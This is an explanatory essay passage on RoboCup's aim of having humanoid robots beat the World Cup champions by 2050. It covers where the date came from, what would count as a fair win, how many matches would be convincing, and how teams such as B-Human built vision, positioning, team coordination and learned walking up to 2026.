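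The date probably first appeared in print in *RoboCup Humanoid Challenge* (1998), a paper that Kitano and Asada presented at a robotics conference. Its subtitle adapts Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon with the phrase "One Small Step for A Robot". Honda had begun showing walking humanoids in public in December 1996, which may have made a team of humanoid robots seem more achievable.

RoboCup's official goal is for a team of "fully autonomous humanoid" robots to beat "the winner of the most recent World Cup" by "the middle of the 21st century". The robots need to win only one game, played under "the official rules of FIFA".

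The deadline soon came to be given as 2050 rather than "mid-21st century". Stone, Asada and colleagues wrote "by the year 2050" in *RoboCup-2000* (November 2000). Burkhard used both versions in *The road to RoboCup 2050* (2002), with 2050 in the title and "by mid-21st century" in the abstract. Kitano, by then RoboCup's president, also gave the date as 2050 in Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002). Nobody seems to have chosen to change the deadline, and the two versions strictly agree, since the 21st century runs from 2001 to 2100 and its exact midpoint is the end of 2050. Read leniently, though, "mid-21st century" might include a victory in 2053, which "by 2050" would exclude.

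Later accounts often date the deadline to RoboCup's beginning. Smithsonian magazine's *RoboCup*, for example, describes the mid-century aim as the Nagoya meeting's stated objective. Kitano may have mentioned such a date in conversation by then, but the 1997 paper and greeting suggest that the organisers had not yet adopted it.

### A landmark like Apollo, a test like chess

Kitano and colleagues called building a robot football team a landmark project, and their model was the Apollo programme. They used the term "grand challenge" for a project whose success would itself bring large social benefits, which they admitted a robot football team would not. Landing a person on the Moon had little direct economic value, but they argued that the technology developed for it strengthened American industry. They thought a good landmark goal had to be too difficult for existing methods, exciting to a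 wide public, and likely to produce technology that future industries could use.

Such a goal also has to break down into smaller ones. NASA flew the Mercury and Gemini missions before Apollo, and RoboCup's first subgoal was to build teams that "play reasonably well with modified rules". The organisers planned to make the rules harder as the robots improved. In early 1998 RoboCup banned overhead cameras for middle-sized robots but still allowed them for small ones. It expected to remove the walls around the field and introduce the offside rule later.

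Some subgoals were separate tests. At the 2000 tournament, twelve teams in the league for Sony's four-legged robots could attempt a striker challenge. The organisers put one robot and a ball at random places on the field and gave the robot three minutes to score. Six teams succeeded, in an average of 90 seconds. The RoboCup Humanoid League's 2014 *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League RoadMap* ends with full-length outdoor matches against human teams. Robots at that stage must be at least 140 centimetres tall, and one of the tests is to outrun an Olympic champion.

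The founders' other model was chess, which had given AI researchers a standard problem on which to compare methods. They thought it had worked well because a program's rating measured its progress. In the usual rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. A program 200 points behind should therefore score about 0.24. Because programs played rated people, researchers could see how far they were from the champion.

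RoboCup has no equivalent because its robots mostly play one another. A tournament shows which team is best, but not how close any of them is to professional footballers. Rule changes also make it hard to compare years. A team that scores less often than last year's winner may be better if it is playing on a larger field without an overhead camera. Making the game more realistic is a reasonable tradeoff, but it leaves RoboCup without the clear measure of progress that made chess attractive as a model.

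### Why football is unlike chess

Kitano and colleagues set out five differences between the two games. The last column below explains the difficulty each one causes.

| Feature | Chess | Football | Difficulty for the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Static | Dynamic | The situation changes while they plan |
| Change of state | Players take turns | Real time | A good decision can come too late |
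| Information | Complete | Incomplete | They must estimate what they cannot see |
| Sensor readings | Symbolic | Non-symbolic | They must find the ball in an image |
| Control | Central | Distributed | Each player decides with limited communication |

Deep Blue could rely on search because the legal moves in chess can be listed, each has an exactly predictable result, and the program had minutes to compare them. In RoboCup's small-size league in 2000, the ball travelled at over 3 metres a second on a field the size of a table-tennis table, so it could cross the field in under a second. One team's vision system had a delay of only a sixtieth of a second, but the ball moved 5 centimetres in that time.

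Sensor readings were just as troublesome. A chess program receives the position of each piece as input, but the University of New South Wales team had to teach its four-legged robots to recognise the ball, the goals and other players by colour. The team labelled every pixel by hand in 25 sample images of 88 by 60 pixels, a total of 132,000 pixels, and had to repeat the work whenever the lighting changed.

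A robot also needs both quick reactions and a plan. Kitano and colleagues pointed out that a purely reactive robot can chase the ball but has no strategy, while one that reasons everything through will be too slow. Adding team-mates makes this harder. Constantly sharing plans helps players coordinate well but takes time. If they rarely share them, they can react faster but may all run to the same place.

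In practice, the early leagues removed some of these difficulties. Like Mackworth, most small-size teams in 2000 used a camera above the field and one computer beside it, which gave them nearly complete information and central control. Three of the sixteen teams relied on cameras mounted on the robots, and none of them reached the finals.

The comparison also leaves out the player's body. All five rows are about information and decisions, and a simulated match without robots can have most of the features in the football column. Peter Stone, by then RoboCup's president, stressed in AIhub's *RoboCup and its role in the history and future of AI* (2021) that football, unlike chess or Go, is a physical game. A robot team with perfect tactics could still lose to people who run faster and kick harder.

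### Sixty-six years and fifty-one

The founders justified the length of the project with two earlier achievements. RoboCup's official page says it took "only 50 years" to get from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo mission, and the same time to get from the digital computer to Deep Blue. The first claim is wrong, since the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and Apollo 11 landed sixty-six years later, in 1969. Stone (2003) showed those two years on a slide in *Progress and Research Results In Robot Soccer* to answer whether RoboCup could accomplish its goal. The second claim is close enough, since the early electronic computer ENIAC went on public display in 1946 and Deep Blue beat Kasparov fifty-one years later.

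RoboCup's *Media* FAQ page, written in about 2001, adds a third example: the time between Watson and Crick's description of the structure of DNA in 1953 and the complete human genome, which the page dates to 2001. It concludes that "50 years is enough". Researchers had published only a draft of the genome in 2001, and they announced the finished sequence in 2003, exactly fifty years after Watson and Crick's description.

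If the count starts at the Nagoya tournament, the chess interval leads to 2048 and the correct flight interval to 2063. But other starting points are possible. WABOT-1, a full-size humanoid that researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo built in 1973, might be a closer match to the first flight than a tournament is, and sixty-six years from then is 2039. The Moon project could equally start with Kennedy's speech in 1961, which makes it eight years long. With this much freedom in choosing the start, the method can support almost any date.

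A more serious problem is that the founders went looking for successes, so their examples are almost no evidence of how often such ambitions succeed. Suppose an optimist believes that 90 per cent succeed within about fifty years, and a pessimist believes that 5 per cent do. If somebody picked two at random and both had succeeded, the optimist would have given that result a probability of 0.9² = 0.81 and the pessimist 0.05² = 0.0025, so the evidence would favour the optimist by 324 to 1. But anyone looking for successes can find two, whether the optimist or the pessimist is right. A person looking for failures could have picked fusion power, which physicists have been working on since the 1950s and which still supplies no electricity to the grid.

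The examples show that fifty years can be long enough for so large a change. Whether it is long enough for football depends on how similar the cases are. Apollo's engineers knew from physics how fast a rocket had to go, had about 400,000 people working on the programme at its peak, and did not have to beat an opponent. Chess is a better comparison because it has a human champion to beat. But by the time computers were winning chess tournaments, researchers had a method that improved predictably as hardware got faster. RoboCup's founders had no such method for running or tackling. Chess also shows that predicted dates can be wrong, since Simon and Newell had expected to need only ten years.

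### Goal or forecast

RoboCup's founders usually called the date a goal. The official page says that the goal "will not be met in the near future" and that it may sound overly ambitious. The science columnist Willett (2002) reported that researchers conceded 2050 was a long shot but thought the attempt would be worthwhile anyway because it would lead to more useful robots.

Journalists often turned the goal into a forecast. Masayuki Kitano, a reporter who shares the founder's surname, opened *Get ready for RoboCup* (2002) by writing that robots "could be calling the shots" by mid-century, and only then quoted Asada on "our goal". Smithsonian magazine's headline said robots "will beat" the champions, though the article described the goal as a stand-in for robotics research. Robohub's *What has twenty years of RoboCup taught us* (2017) made the strongest claim, that robots were "on the threshold"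 of beating human players at the World Cup. Nine years later, the German team B-Human had played in the first eleven-a-side humanoid matches, but its robots still had to learn to track and play a ball in the air. *B-Human '26* (2026) lists this as the top priority for future work.

The organisers are partly responsible for the goal being read as a prediction. On the questions page, RoboCup explains why one can "reasonably project" a robot victory in 2050 by listing historical examples and declaring fifty years sufficient. That is a prediction, and readers will be able to check it in 2050. But RoboCup predicted only a machine that would outperform people at football and could do nothing else by itself. Asked whether human intelligence, language and movement would be fully reproducible by then, it answered no, so it is a mistake to cite the 2050 goal as a forecast of human-level machine intelligence.

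If the date is only a goal, the founders' main claim is about the technology produced along the way, and that claim can be checked long before 2050. Their best example is probably Kiva Systems, a company co-founded by Raffaello D'Andrea, who had led Cornell University's champion small-size team. Kiva's robots carry warehouse shelves to the workers who pack orders, and Amazon bought the company in 2012 for $775 million. One successful company does not show how much RoboCup contributed, since D'Andrea might have built warehouse robots without it. But Kiva's robots had to move quickly around one another in a shared space, a problem his football team had spent years working on.

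## What would count as surpassing a brain or beating the champions

People can agree on what a machine has done and still disagree on whether a prediction about it came true. Brooks does not count San Francisco's taxis as driverless, but many of their passengers do, and neither side is mistaken about how the cars work. "Surpass the brain" can lead to the same kind of dispute because forecasters have used it for several different events. The meaning of "beat the champions" also depends on what kind of robot may play, though the phrase sounds clearer.

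### Four meanings of "surpass"

Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that a machine would surpass the human brain by the end of 2025. Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as surpassing the brain.

| Criterion | When a machine met it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2005 by Moravec's estimate of the brain, 2011 by Kurzweil's, 2018 by the top of Carlsmith's range | Right |
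| A fixed test | 1997 for chess, 2025 for Turing's five-minute game | Already true for chess, just in time for Turing's game |
| Nearly all intellectual work | Not by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Economic replacement of workers | Not by the end of 2025 | Wrong |

Computing speed is the easiest criterion to check but the least informative about what a machine can do, because a supercomputer that only forecasts the weather meets it.

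A fixed test at least requires the machine to do something, and everyone can see the result. But engineers can build a machine just for the test, as they did with Deep Blue, so its victory was evidence of little beyond its ability to play chess.

"Nearly all intellectual work" comes closest to what Simon and Minsky were predicting, and it is the hardest of the four to define. If an office job has twenty tasks and a machine can do all but one, which takes up half the working week, the machine can do 95 per cent of the job by number of tasks but only 50 per cent by time. Forecasters also need to say whether the machine has to match an ordinary person or, as in one version of Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, experts in every field, because machines could meet one standard years before the other.

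Economic replacement shows up in employment statistics, but it also depends on prices, laws and what customers like. Companies replaced receptionists with recorded phone menus that were much worse at the job, while chess players still earn prize money though computers have long been better than all of them. This criterion suits forecasts about wages, but the breadth of work a machine can do is a better measure for claims about the brain.

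### A wall in goal and a cannon up front

RoboCup's goal specifies the opponent and the rules but still leaves a loophole. In *The human in the loop*, Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot the size and shape of the goalmouth that stands in it, and another that loads the ball into a cannon and fires it into the corner. Such a team could hardly lose, and "nobody would be particularly impressed". Itsuki Noda, then RoboCup's president, told Vice in 2015 that beating people would not be so hard, since engineers could build a very powerful kicking machine and a goalkeeper faster than the ball. He thought it would be harder to make robots that understand people and never injure them.

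Rossi and colleagues note that FIFA's rules do not restrict the size or shape of players. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which consists of FIFA and the four British football associations, is responsible for the rules. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026) allow each team up to eleven players, including a goalkeeper, and still set no maximum height, width or strength. The goal measures 7.32 by 2.44 metres, and nothing in the Laws explicitly bars a player as wide and tall as that. A referee might still object, because IFAB expects referees to ask what football would "want/expect" where the Laws have no direct answer, and that presumably excludes a player who fills the goal.

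However, the same Laws exclude every robot if read literally. IFAB's glossary defines any object as an "outside agent", the same category as a dog that runs onto the field, and referees must normally disallow a goal if an outside agent interfered with play. The FA's *The Players' Equipment* (2026), which reproduces Law 4, bars players from wearing or using electronic or communication equipment, apart from approved tracking devices. A robot consists largely of electronic equipment. These rules were obviously written for people, but RoboCup's goal requires a match that complies with them. Only IFAB can permit changes, so the robots' side would have to negotiate an exception, and the champions could ask for limits on the robots in return.

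The word "humanoid" in RoboCup's goal excludes the wall, and RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* also requires robots in its 2026 league to have human-like symmetry and weight distribution. The largest division is for robots under 190 centimetres and 80 kilograms, according to RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026). None of these requirements limits how hard a robot can kick. A ball kicked at 300 miles an hour would reach a goal 25 metres away in about a fifth of a second, roughly the time a goalkeeper needs to start moving.

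### Handicaps for robots

In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) proposed limits that would make a robot victory convincing. The table combines the descriptions from theScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports* and Rossi and colleagues' paper.

| Aspect | Proposed limit | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Two arms, two legs, no bigger than the biggest human player | A goalkeeper that fills the goal |
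| Vision | At most two cameras, both facing forward | Seeing in every direction at once |
| Speed and strength | No faster and no harder a kick than the human maximum | A cannon in the shape of a leg |
| Team totals | Combined size, speed, kicking strength and accuracy no greater than the best professional team's | Eleven copies of a perfect player |
| Differences | Team-mates with somewhat different abilities | A team of identical machines |
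| Communication | Only sounds that people can hear | Sharing everything by radio |
| Coaching | Robot coaches on a similar footing to human ones | Steering players from the touchline |

The limit on team totals matters because the individual limits alone would let every robot match the best human, and no human team has eleven players who are each as fast as the fastest, as tall as the tallest and as accurate as the best free-kick taker. Suppose the fastest professional runs at 36 kilometres an hour, and the players of the best team average 33. Eleven robots running at 36 would each be within the individual limit, but their speeds would add up to 396, compared with 363 for the human team.

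RoboCup's teams do not yet try to meet the requirement for differences. One company, Booster Robotics, made all 22 robots in the first eleven-a-side humanoid match (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*).

Height and running speed are easy to measure, but accuracy is not, because a professional's passing depends on the defenders closing in. A fair comparison would put robots and people through the same passing and shooting drills against defenders.

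Robots restricted to audible sound could still share information much faster than people can by speaking. A professional field of 105 by 68 metres contains 714,000 squares ten centimetres wide, so a robot needs 20 bits to specify one of them. The positions of all 22 players and the ball take 23 × 20 = 460 bits. People convey roughly 40 bits a second when they speak, so reading out that list would take about twelve seconds. In the 1970s, computers exchanged 300 bits a second as audible tones through telephone handsets. At that rate a robot could send the list in a second and a half, though crowd noise would slow it down. Rossi and colleagues would allow sounds other than speech, but they warn that people could not work out what the robots intended and would be less willing to trust them. Requiring robots to use ordinary words would solve both problems.

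Human coaches may use phones, tablets and laptops for tactics, but their players may not carry a receiver, and only one person at a time may give tactical instructions from the touchline. A robot coach could follow the same rules by shouting instructions, though this is still some way off. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, told Robohub in *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* that the humanoid league will eventually have to include communication with team-mates, the coach and the referee.

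Spectators cannot tell by watching whether a robot is autonomous. *机器人运动会探营｜世界杯后，轮到机器人在绿茵场上“较劲”了* (韦, 2026) reports that journalists visiting a training base in Beijing in July 2026 saw a robot score from near the halfway line while a person operated it with a controller. The rules of that summer's World Humanoid Robot Games banned remote control and any "remote brain", meaning a computer off the field that makes the robot's decisions. Officials could inspect operating logs before, during and after a match, and disqualify a team for hidden interference. A match against the champions would need checks at least as thorough.

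One objection to all these handicaps is that nobody slowed Deep Blue down to Kasparov's two or three positions a second. Rossi and colleagues answer that chess tests only thinking, so a computer that wins by any means is better at chess, whereas football also tests the body. This is a good answer, because cars have been faster than sprinters for over a century and nobody concludes that they are better athletes. If robots won only because they were faster and stronger, the match would show nothing new about machines. To win with human speed and strength, they would have to be better at controlling their bodies, reading the game or working together.

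Even then, some philosophers would object. López Frías and Pérez Triviño (2016) argue in *Will robots ever play sports?* that a robot that seems to be playing may not really be doing so. López Frías told theScore that playing a sport means "adopting a specific attitude toward the game", as well as following the rules and using skills. Stone and his colleagues reply that if a match against a serious human team is recognisable as football, the robots are playing it. Their standard is the only workable one for scoring a prediction, because a referee cannot check a robot's attitude, whereas spectators can see whether a match looks like football.

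### Would the champions agree to play?

The champions are unlikely to agree unless they believe they will leave the field uninjured. Rossi and colleagues consider a wheeled robot from RoboCup's middle-size league, which can weigh 40 kilograms and travel at 4 metres a second. Its momentum is 40 × 4 = 160 kilogram-metres per second. If it hits someone and stops within a hundredth of a second, the average force is

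160 ÷ 0.01 = 16,000 newtons,

about the weight of a 1.6-tonne car. This assumes that the robot stops dead. If it and an 80-kilogram person moved off together, the force would be a third lower, which is still dangerous. Soft padding helps by making the collision last longer. Five hundredths of a second instead of one would cut the force to a fifth. The league already requires bumpers, but it designed the requirement for collisions between robots.

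An 80-kilogram humanoid sprinting at 8 metres a second would have four times that momentum. Footballers of the same weight and speed collide with as much momentum, but their flesh gives way and they instinctively turn or brace before an impact. Engineers therefore have to make the robot soft as well as limit its weight and speed to human levels.

The existing rules on fouls would cover some of the risk. A referee must send off any player who uses excessive force. The FA's *Fouls and Misconduct* (2026) also classes it as dangerous play when a player going for the ball keeps a nearby opponent from playing it "for fear of injury". If people were afraid to tackle a hard, heavy robot, a strict referee could award them a free kick almost every time the robot challenged for the ball.

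A robot can also be too careful. When two players run for the same ball, each judges whether the other will pull out. If the champions know that the robots will always avoid contact, they can win every such ball by running straight at it. Rossi and colleagues compare this to people driving more recklessly around self-driving cars. They suggest that robots could weigh the risk of injury against the value of winning the ball, and play more assertively against aggressive opponents. But people judge aggression more harshly when it comes from a robot, and the researchers concede that it may be impossible to reconcile safety with competitiveness. If the champions won by exploiting the robots' caution, that would not show that they were better at football.

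Even if the robots were safe, the champions would be risking their reputation, and their clubs would worry about injuries. Kasparov also risked his reputation in 1997, but IBM offered a purse of $1.1 million. The footballers' clubs might want far more. If nobody can arrange the match, RoboCup will miss its goal however well the robots play.

It is also unclear who the champions would be. If the World Cup keeps its four-year cycle, the reigning men's champions will be the 2046 winners until the summer of 2050. RoboCup's goal does not specify men, so the champions could also be the winners of the 2047 women's tournament.

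### Is one win enough?

RoboCup's goal requires the robots to win only one game. Football has few goals, so the weaker side often wins. Suppose the champions would average two goals a match against the robots, and the robots one. If each side scores at a steady rate, independently of the other, a side that averages *m* goals scores exactly *k* with probability

*m*ᵏ *e*⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. This is the Poisson distribution, a standard rough model of football scores. The robots score exactly once with probability 0.368, and the champions fail to score with probability 0.135, so the robots win 1–0 in 0.368 × 0.135, or 5 per cent, of matches. They win with exactly two goals in 7.5 per cent, with three in 4.1 per cent and with four or more in 1.7 per cent. In total, a team half as good at scoring wins 18 per cent of the time.

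Another 21 per cent of matches end in a draw. If a penalty shoot-out then decided the winner, robots that never missed a penalty could raise their chances of winning to nearly 39 per cent, even though they would still be much weaker in open play.

Repeated attempts make one win even less impressive. The table compares three standards for robots of different strengths.

| Average goals, robots–champions | Robots win a single match | Robots win at least one of five | Robots win at least three of five |
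|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 18% | 64% | 5% |
| 1.5–1.5 | 38% | 91% | 28% |
| 2–1 | 61% | 99% | 69% |

A single win is 3.3 times as likely if the robots are the stronger side (bottom row) as if they are the weaker one (top row), so it is only modest evidence that they are stronger. Three wins out of five are about fifteen times as likely for the stronger side as for the weaker one. Allowing five attempts and counting any win is the worst standard, because both kinds of team would usually succeed. The model leaves out tactics, such as a losing side pushing forward, but more realistic assumptions would not make a single result reliable.

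People accept a single match to decide who gets the World Cup trophy, but fans go on arguing about which team was better. Deep Blue and Kasparov played six games, and AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five.

### Terms to settle beforehand

Stone told theScore that AI researchers have learned to set such dates after their own retirement because they are so uncertain. The people who chose 2050 may not be around then to explain what they meant, which is a good reason to write down now what would count as success.

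An enthusiast and a sceptic could agree on a test of whether a machine has surpassed the brain at nearly all intellectual work. Judges choose 200 occupations and draw tasks from each at random, in proportion to the hours people spend on them. Some tasks take weeks, and the judges keep them all secret until the test. A machine and an experienced professional do each task with the same materials, and nobody helps the machine. Other professionals then compare the results without knowing which is which. The machine passes if they prefer its work in more than half of the comparisons in at least 190 occupations. A machine exactly as good as the professionals would fail, because chance alone would leave it at or below half in about a hundred occupations. Enthusiasts would not have to wait for employers to buy the machine, and the secret, randomly drawn tasks would assure sceptics that nobody had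 built it for a few familiar tests.

For football, the terms could be:

- The robots meet Stone, Quinlan and Hester's limits in measurements before the match, speak in ordinary words, and pass a collision test that an independent safety body sets.
- All computing takes place on board, and inspectors from both sides have access to the logs.
- The matches last ninety minutes on a full-size field, with human referees and written exceptions from IFAB for the robots' electronics.
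- The opponents are the reigning men's champions with their first-choice team. If they decline, the invitation passes to the other semi-finalists in order of finish.
- One win by the end of 2050, without a shoot-out, meets RoboCup's goal as written, provided that the opponents are the champions and the two sides have announced the match as the only attempt. To establish that the robots are better, they have to win three matches out of five.

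If all four semi-finalists decline, any bet on which side is better is void.

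## Robot football from 1997 to 2026

No robot team could play a match on those terms today. RoboCup has held tournaments since 1997, which provide a record of what its robots could do and when. Progress toward the 2050 goal has been uneven, because wheeled robots improved quickly while robots with legs improved slowly for about twenty years and then much faster in 2025 and 2026.

### Wheels before legs

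The first tournament, in Nagoya, had simulated matches and two leagues for wheeled robots. Noda, Suzuki and colleagues (1998) reported in *RoboCup-97* that more than 5,000 spectators attended and that a prize went to a simulated team developed partly by genetic programming. Sean Luke of the University of Maryland had used this method, which generates many programs, keeps the ones that play best and recombines their parts.

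The middle-size robots carried their own cameras and played with a full-size football. In 1997 they played up to four a side on a walled field of 9 by 5 metres, usually at less than a metre a second. The organisers removed the walls in 2002 and the coloured goals in 2008, and by 2007 they had enlarged the field to 18 by 12 metres. By 2011 some robots exceeded 4 metres a second, and a fast robot that dribbled the length of the field did better than a team that passed. In 2012 the organisers banned dribbling over the halfway line, and the robots then slowed down and began to pass. According to *Tech United Eindhoven Middle Size League Winner 2024* (2025), they by then played five a side on a field of 22 by 14 metres.

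*RoboCup Robot Soccer History 1997* (Veloso and Stone, 2012) reports that a human team of RoboCup's trustees, the researchers who oversee the competition, has played the middle-size champions every year since 2007. The robots scored their first goal against the trustees in 2014 and several more later, but the trustees had not lost a match when Rossi and colleagues described the series in 2024.

A 2022 match in Portugal was closer. Tech United, the team from Eindhoven, played the professional women's team of the club Vitória SC. The women took a three-goal lead, but the robots drew level at 4–4 and then scored four penalties to the women's three. The score is poor evidence of how good the robots were. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Tech United recaptures European robot soccer title in Portugal* says the women were "by no means playing at full strength" and gave the robots a lot of space.

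### Twenty years of learning to walk

Humanoid robots first competed in Fukuoka, Japan, in 2002. *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) describes a dozen university teams whose robots ranged from 20 to 180 centimetres tall. The events were balancing on one leg, taking penalties and performing a freestyle demonstration for judges. Many robots needed a remote control or a cable because they could not carry enough batteries and computing power. To encourage teams to build their own robots, the organisers reduced the scores of commercial ones by 20 per cent.

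Progress was fast at first. By 2004 every robot in the competition acted autonomously, and in 2005 robots under 60 centimetres began to play two against two. By 2008 most teams could walk reliably on flat carpet.

RoboCup also had a league in which every team used the same robot, so only the software differed. It began with Sony's four-legged Aibo. After Sony stopped making the Aibo, the league switched in 2008 to the Nao, a humanoid under 60 centimetres tall made by the French company Aldebaran. Nao teams had two players in 2008, five by 2013 and eventually seven.

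| Year | Robots | Players a side | Field area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Wheeled, middle size | Up to 4 | 45 m² |
| 2008 | Nao | 2 | 30 m² |
| 2013 | Nao | 5 | 54 m² |
| 2024 | Wheeled, middle size | 5 | 308 m² |
| 2026 | Humanoids, Beijing tournaments | 5 | 308 m² |
| 2026 | Humanoids, demonstration in Incheon | 11 | 308 m² |

Larger humanoids progressed much more slowly. In 2010 the tallest were too fragile to survive a fall, and some weighed over 40 kilograms, which made them dangerous to people and to each other. One robot dribbled and shot while another kept goal, instead of playing a match. In 2013 the trustees complained to all the leagues that progress had been only incremental.

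Ten years later, only four teams entered the league for the largest humanoids, with two robots each. According to *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024), the champions scored 66 goals in the tournament and a preliminary event and conceded none. UCLA (2024) reported that a robot from the next champions, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, fell and broke both arms during a preliminary game in 2024, then won 3–0 without them. Results like these are better evidence of weak opposition than of skilled play. That year Rossi and colleagues wrote that human-sized robots still needed a person walking behind to catch them.

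### From the camera to the ball

*B-Human '26* describes in detail how the middle-sized champions of 2026 play. Each robot runs well over a hundred software components. One of them, a neural network, marks every ball and robot in the camera image 60 times a second. The team trained it on a public collection of football images and on hand-labelled pictures from its own robots. The camera's wide view stretches objects near the edge of the image, so the program then corrects the ball's position and calculates where each robot is standing.

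Finding the ball in the image gives its direction, but the robot also needs its distance. Most humanoid players have had no depth sensor, Rossi and colleagues explain, so they assume that the ball is on the ground. If the camera is at height *h* and the ball appears at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, then

distance = *h* ÷ tan *θ*.

For a camera 90 centimetres up and an angle of 10 degrees, this gives a distance of 5.1 metres. But a ball seen at the same angle while 45 centimetres off the ground is only half as far away, so the robot will misjudge where to go. B-Human's robots cannot yet track or play high balls.

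To work out its position, a robot looks for lines, the points where they cross, the penalty spots and the centre circle. Since many parts of the field look alike, the program uses a particle filter, which keeps several guesses about where the robot is. After each movement, the program shifts every guess by the distance the robot should have walked and compares the markings that would be visible from each guessed position with those in the image. It drops guesses that fit badly and copies those that fit well.

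Each guess is refined by a Kalman filter, which weights two sources of information by how reliable they are. Suppose that a robot's steps put it 4.0 metres from the touchline, with a typical error of 30 centimetres, and that the camera puts it at 4.4 metres, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The weight on the camera is

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.9,

so the new estimate is 4.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 4.36 metres. B-Human thinks its robots are typically less than about 10 centimetres off, but the team judged this from match videos and recorded data instead of an external tracking system. The robots do not yet detect goals reliably, so an accurate position also matters for shooting.

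The program compares several possible states of the ball, some at rest and some rolling, and uses the most probable. It combines the ball's estimated speed with a model of friction to predict where the ball will stop, so a robot can go there instead of chasing it.

### Ten robots, ten positions

The robots exchange messages over a wireless network. The rules allow each team 12,000 messages a match, or ten a second over twenty minutes. A message contains the robot's position, where it is going and its information about the ball. Since connections often fail at competitions, each robot combines the messages with what its own camera shows of its team-mates. B-Human's robots do not share opponents' positions, so each one considers only the opponents it has recently seen.

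Each message also includes a vote for a formation, such as one defender, one midfielder and two forwards, and the majority decides. B-Human's program then assigns a robot to each position. It chooses the arrangement whose longest walk is shortest, so that the last robot arrives as soon as possible. If two arrangements tie, it compares their second-longest walks, and so on.

Suppose robot A is 1 metre from position X and 4 metres from Y, while robot B is 5 metres from X and 7 from Y. If A goes to X and B to Y, they walk 8 metres in total, and the longer walk is 7 metres. B-Human would instead send A to Y and B to X, because the longer walk is then only 5 metres, although the total rises to 9.

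The goalkeeper is fixed, so an eleven-a-side team has ten field players to assign. The old program checked every arrangement. For the six field players of a Nao team there are 6! = 720, but for ten there are

10! = 3,628,800.

Checking them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, while a new camera image arrives every 17 milliseconds.

The faster method starts by sorting all the distances from shortest to longest and replacing them with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each of these numbers is larger than all the smaller ones together, because

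1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1.

One long walk therefore always outweighs any combination of shorter ones, so the arrangement with the lowest total also keeps the longest walk as short as possible. In the example, the distances 1, 4, 5 and 7 become 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first arrangement totals 1 + 8 = 9 and the swap totals 2 + 4 = 6, so the swap is better. The Hungarian method, published in 1955, can then find the best arrangement without checking every one. B-Human measured a speed-up of about 7,000 times for ten field players, reducing the calculation time to about 0.02 milliseconds.

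One robot then leaves its position to play the ball, usually the one that can get behind the ball and face the opponents' goal soonest. The program adds to a robot's estimated time if it has fallen over or recently lost the ball, and favours the robot already playing the ball so that two robots do not keep swapping. Each robot makes this decision for itself and may get it wrong. B-Human has tuned the system so that two robots are more likely to go for the ball than none. The others stay near their own positions, marking opponents or moving into space for a pass.

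The robot with the ball gives each possible pass two scores, one for the chance that the ball arrives and one for the chance of a goal from there, and multiplies them. If a pass has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and the team-mate would then have a 30 per cent chance of scoring, the pass is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The robot passes unless its own shot looks better. The scores are not measured success rates, because the team designed the formulas based on factors such as how close opponents are to the ball's path and how much of the goal is open.

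B-Human took many of these ideas from other leagues. Simulated teams have played eleven a side for decades, and the paper compares the structure of B-Human's system to systems that simulated teams and teams of small wheeled robots used more than twenty years ago. This is good evidence that running several leagues side by side was useful, because researchers had worked out how to coordinate eleven players long before anyone had eleven humanoids that could walk well enough to benefit.

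### Movement learned in simulation

Until recently, engineers programmed most humanoid walking by hand. A common method was to calculate the robot's zero moment point and plan steps that kept it beneath the supporting foot. The zero moment point is the point under the robot where the ground's push balances the forces that would tip it over. Rossi and colleagues found that such methods let small robots walk on artificial grass with few or no falls. But these methods needed a lot of tuning, assumed fairly flat ground, and were not suitable for running or jumping.

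In reinforcement learning, the program finds the movements by trial and error. Engineers define a reward, for example for moving at the requested speed without falling, and the program adjusts its commands to the joints to increase that reward. An untrained program makes the robot fall constantly, so training takes place in a simulator, where thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once without breaking.

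A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, and a walk that relies on the simulator's errors will fail on a real field. Engineers therefore randomly vary the friction, weights and delays in the simulation and give the simulated robot unexpected shoves. A program that works under all these conditions has a good chance of working on the real robot.

RoboCup teams had experimented with reinforcement learning for years. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* credits the simulation league with pioneering it at RoboCup, and the Nao league with some of the first uses on physical robots. The best-known demonstration came from outside the competition, when researchers at Google DeepMind published results in April 2024 from humanoids 51 centimetres tall that played one against one. The robots first learned to get up and to score as separate skills, then combined them by playing against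 earlier versions of themselves. They walked 181 per cent faster, turned 302 per cent faster, kicked the ball 34 per cent faster and took 63 per cent less time to get up than the same robots using scripted movements. But motion-capture cameras around the field located the ball and the players for them, so the experiment left out much of what a RoboCup robot has to do.

Two years later, every team in the middle division at RoboCup used learned movement, according to DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions*. Many used the movements that came with the robot, but B-Human trained its own for walking, kicking and standing up. Its robots could walk at up to 2 metres a second and turn 120 degrees a second.

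Reports sometimes overstate the role of machine learning. B-Human's paper describes learned movement and a learned detector for balls and robots, but the team's passing depends on the formulas described above, which people wrote. Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026), however, said that B-Human had developed its passing through reinforcement learning.

### Ready-made humanoids

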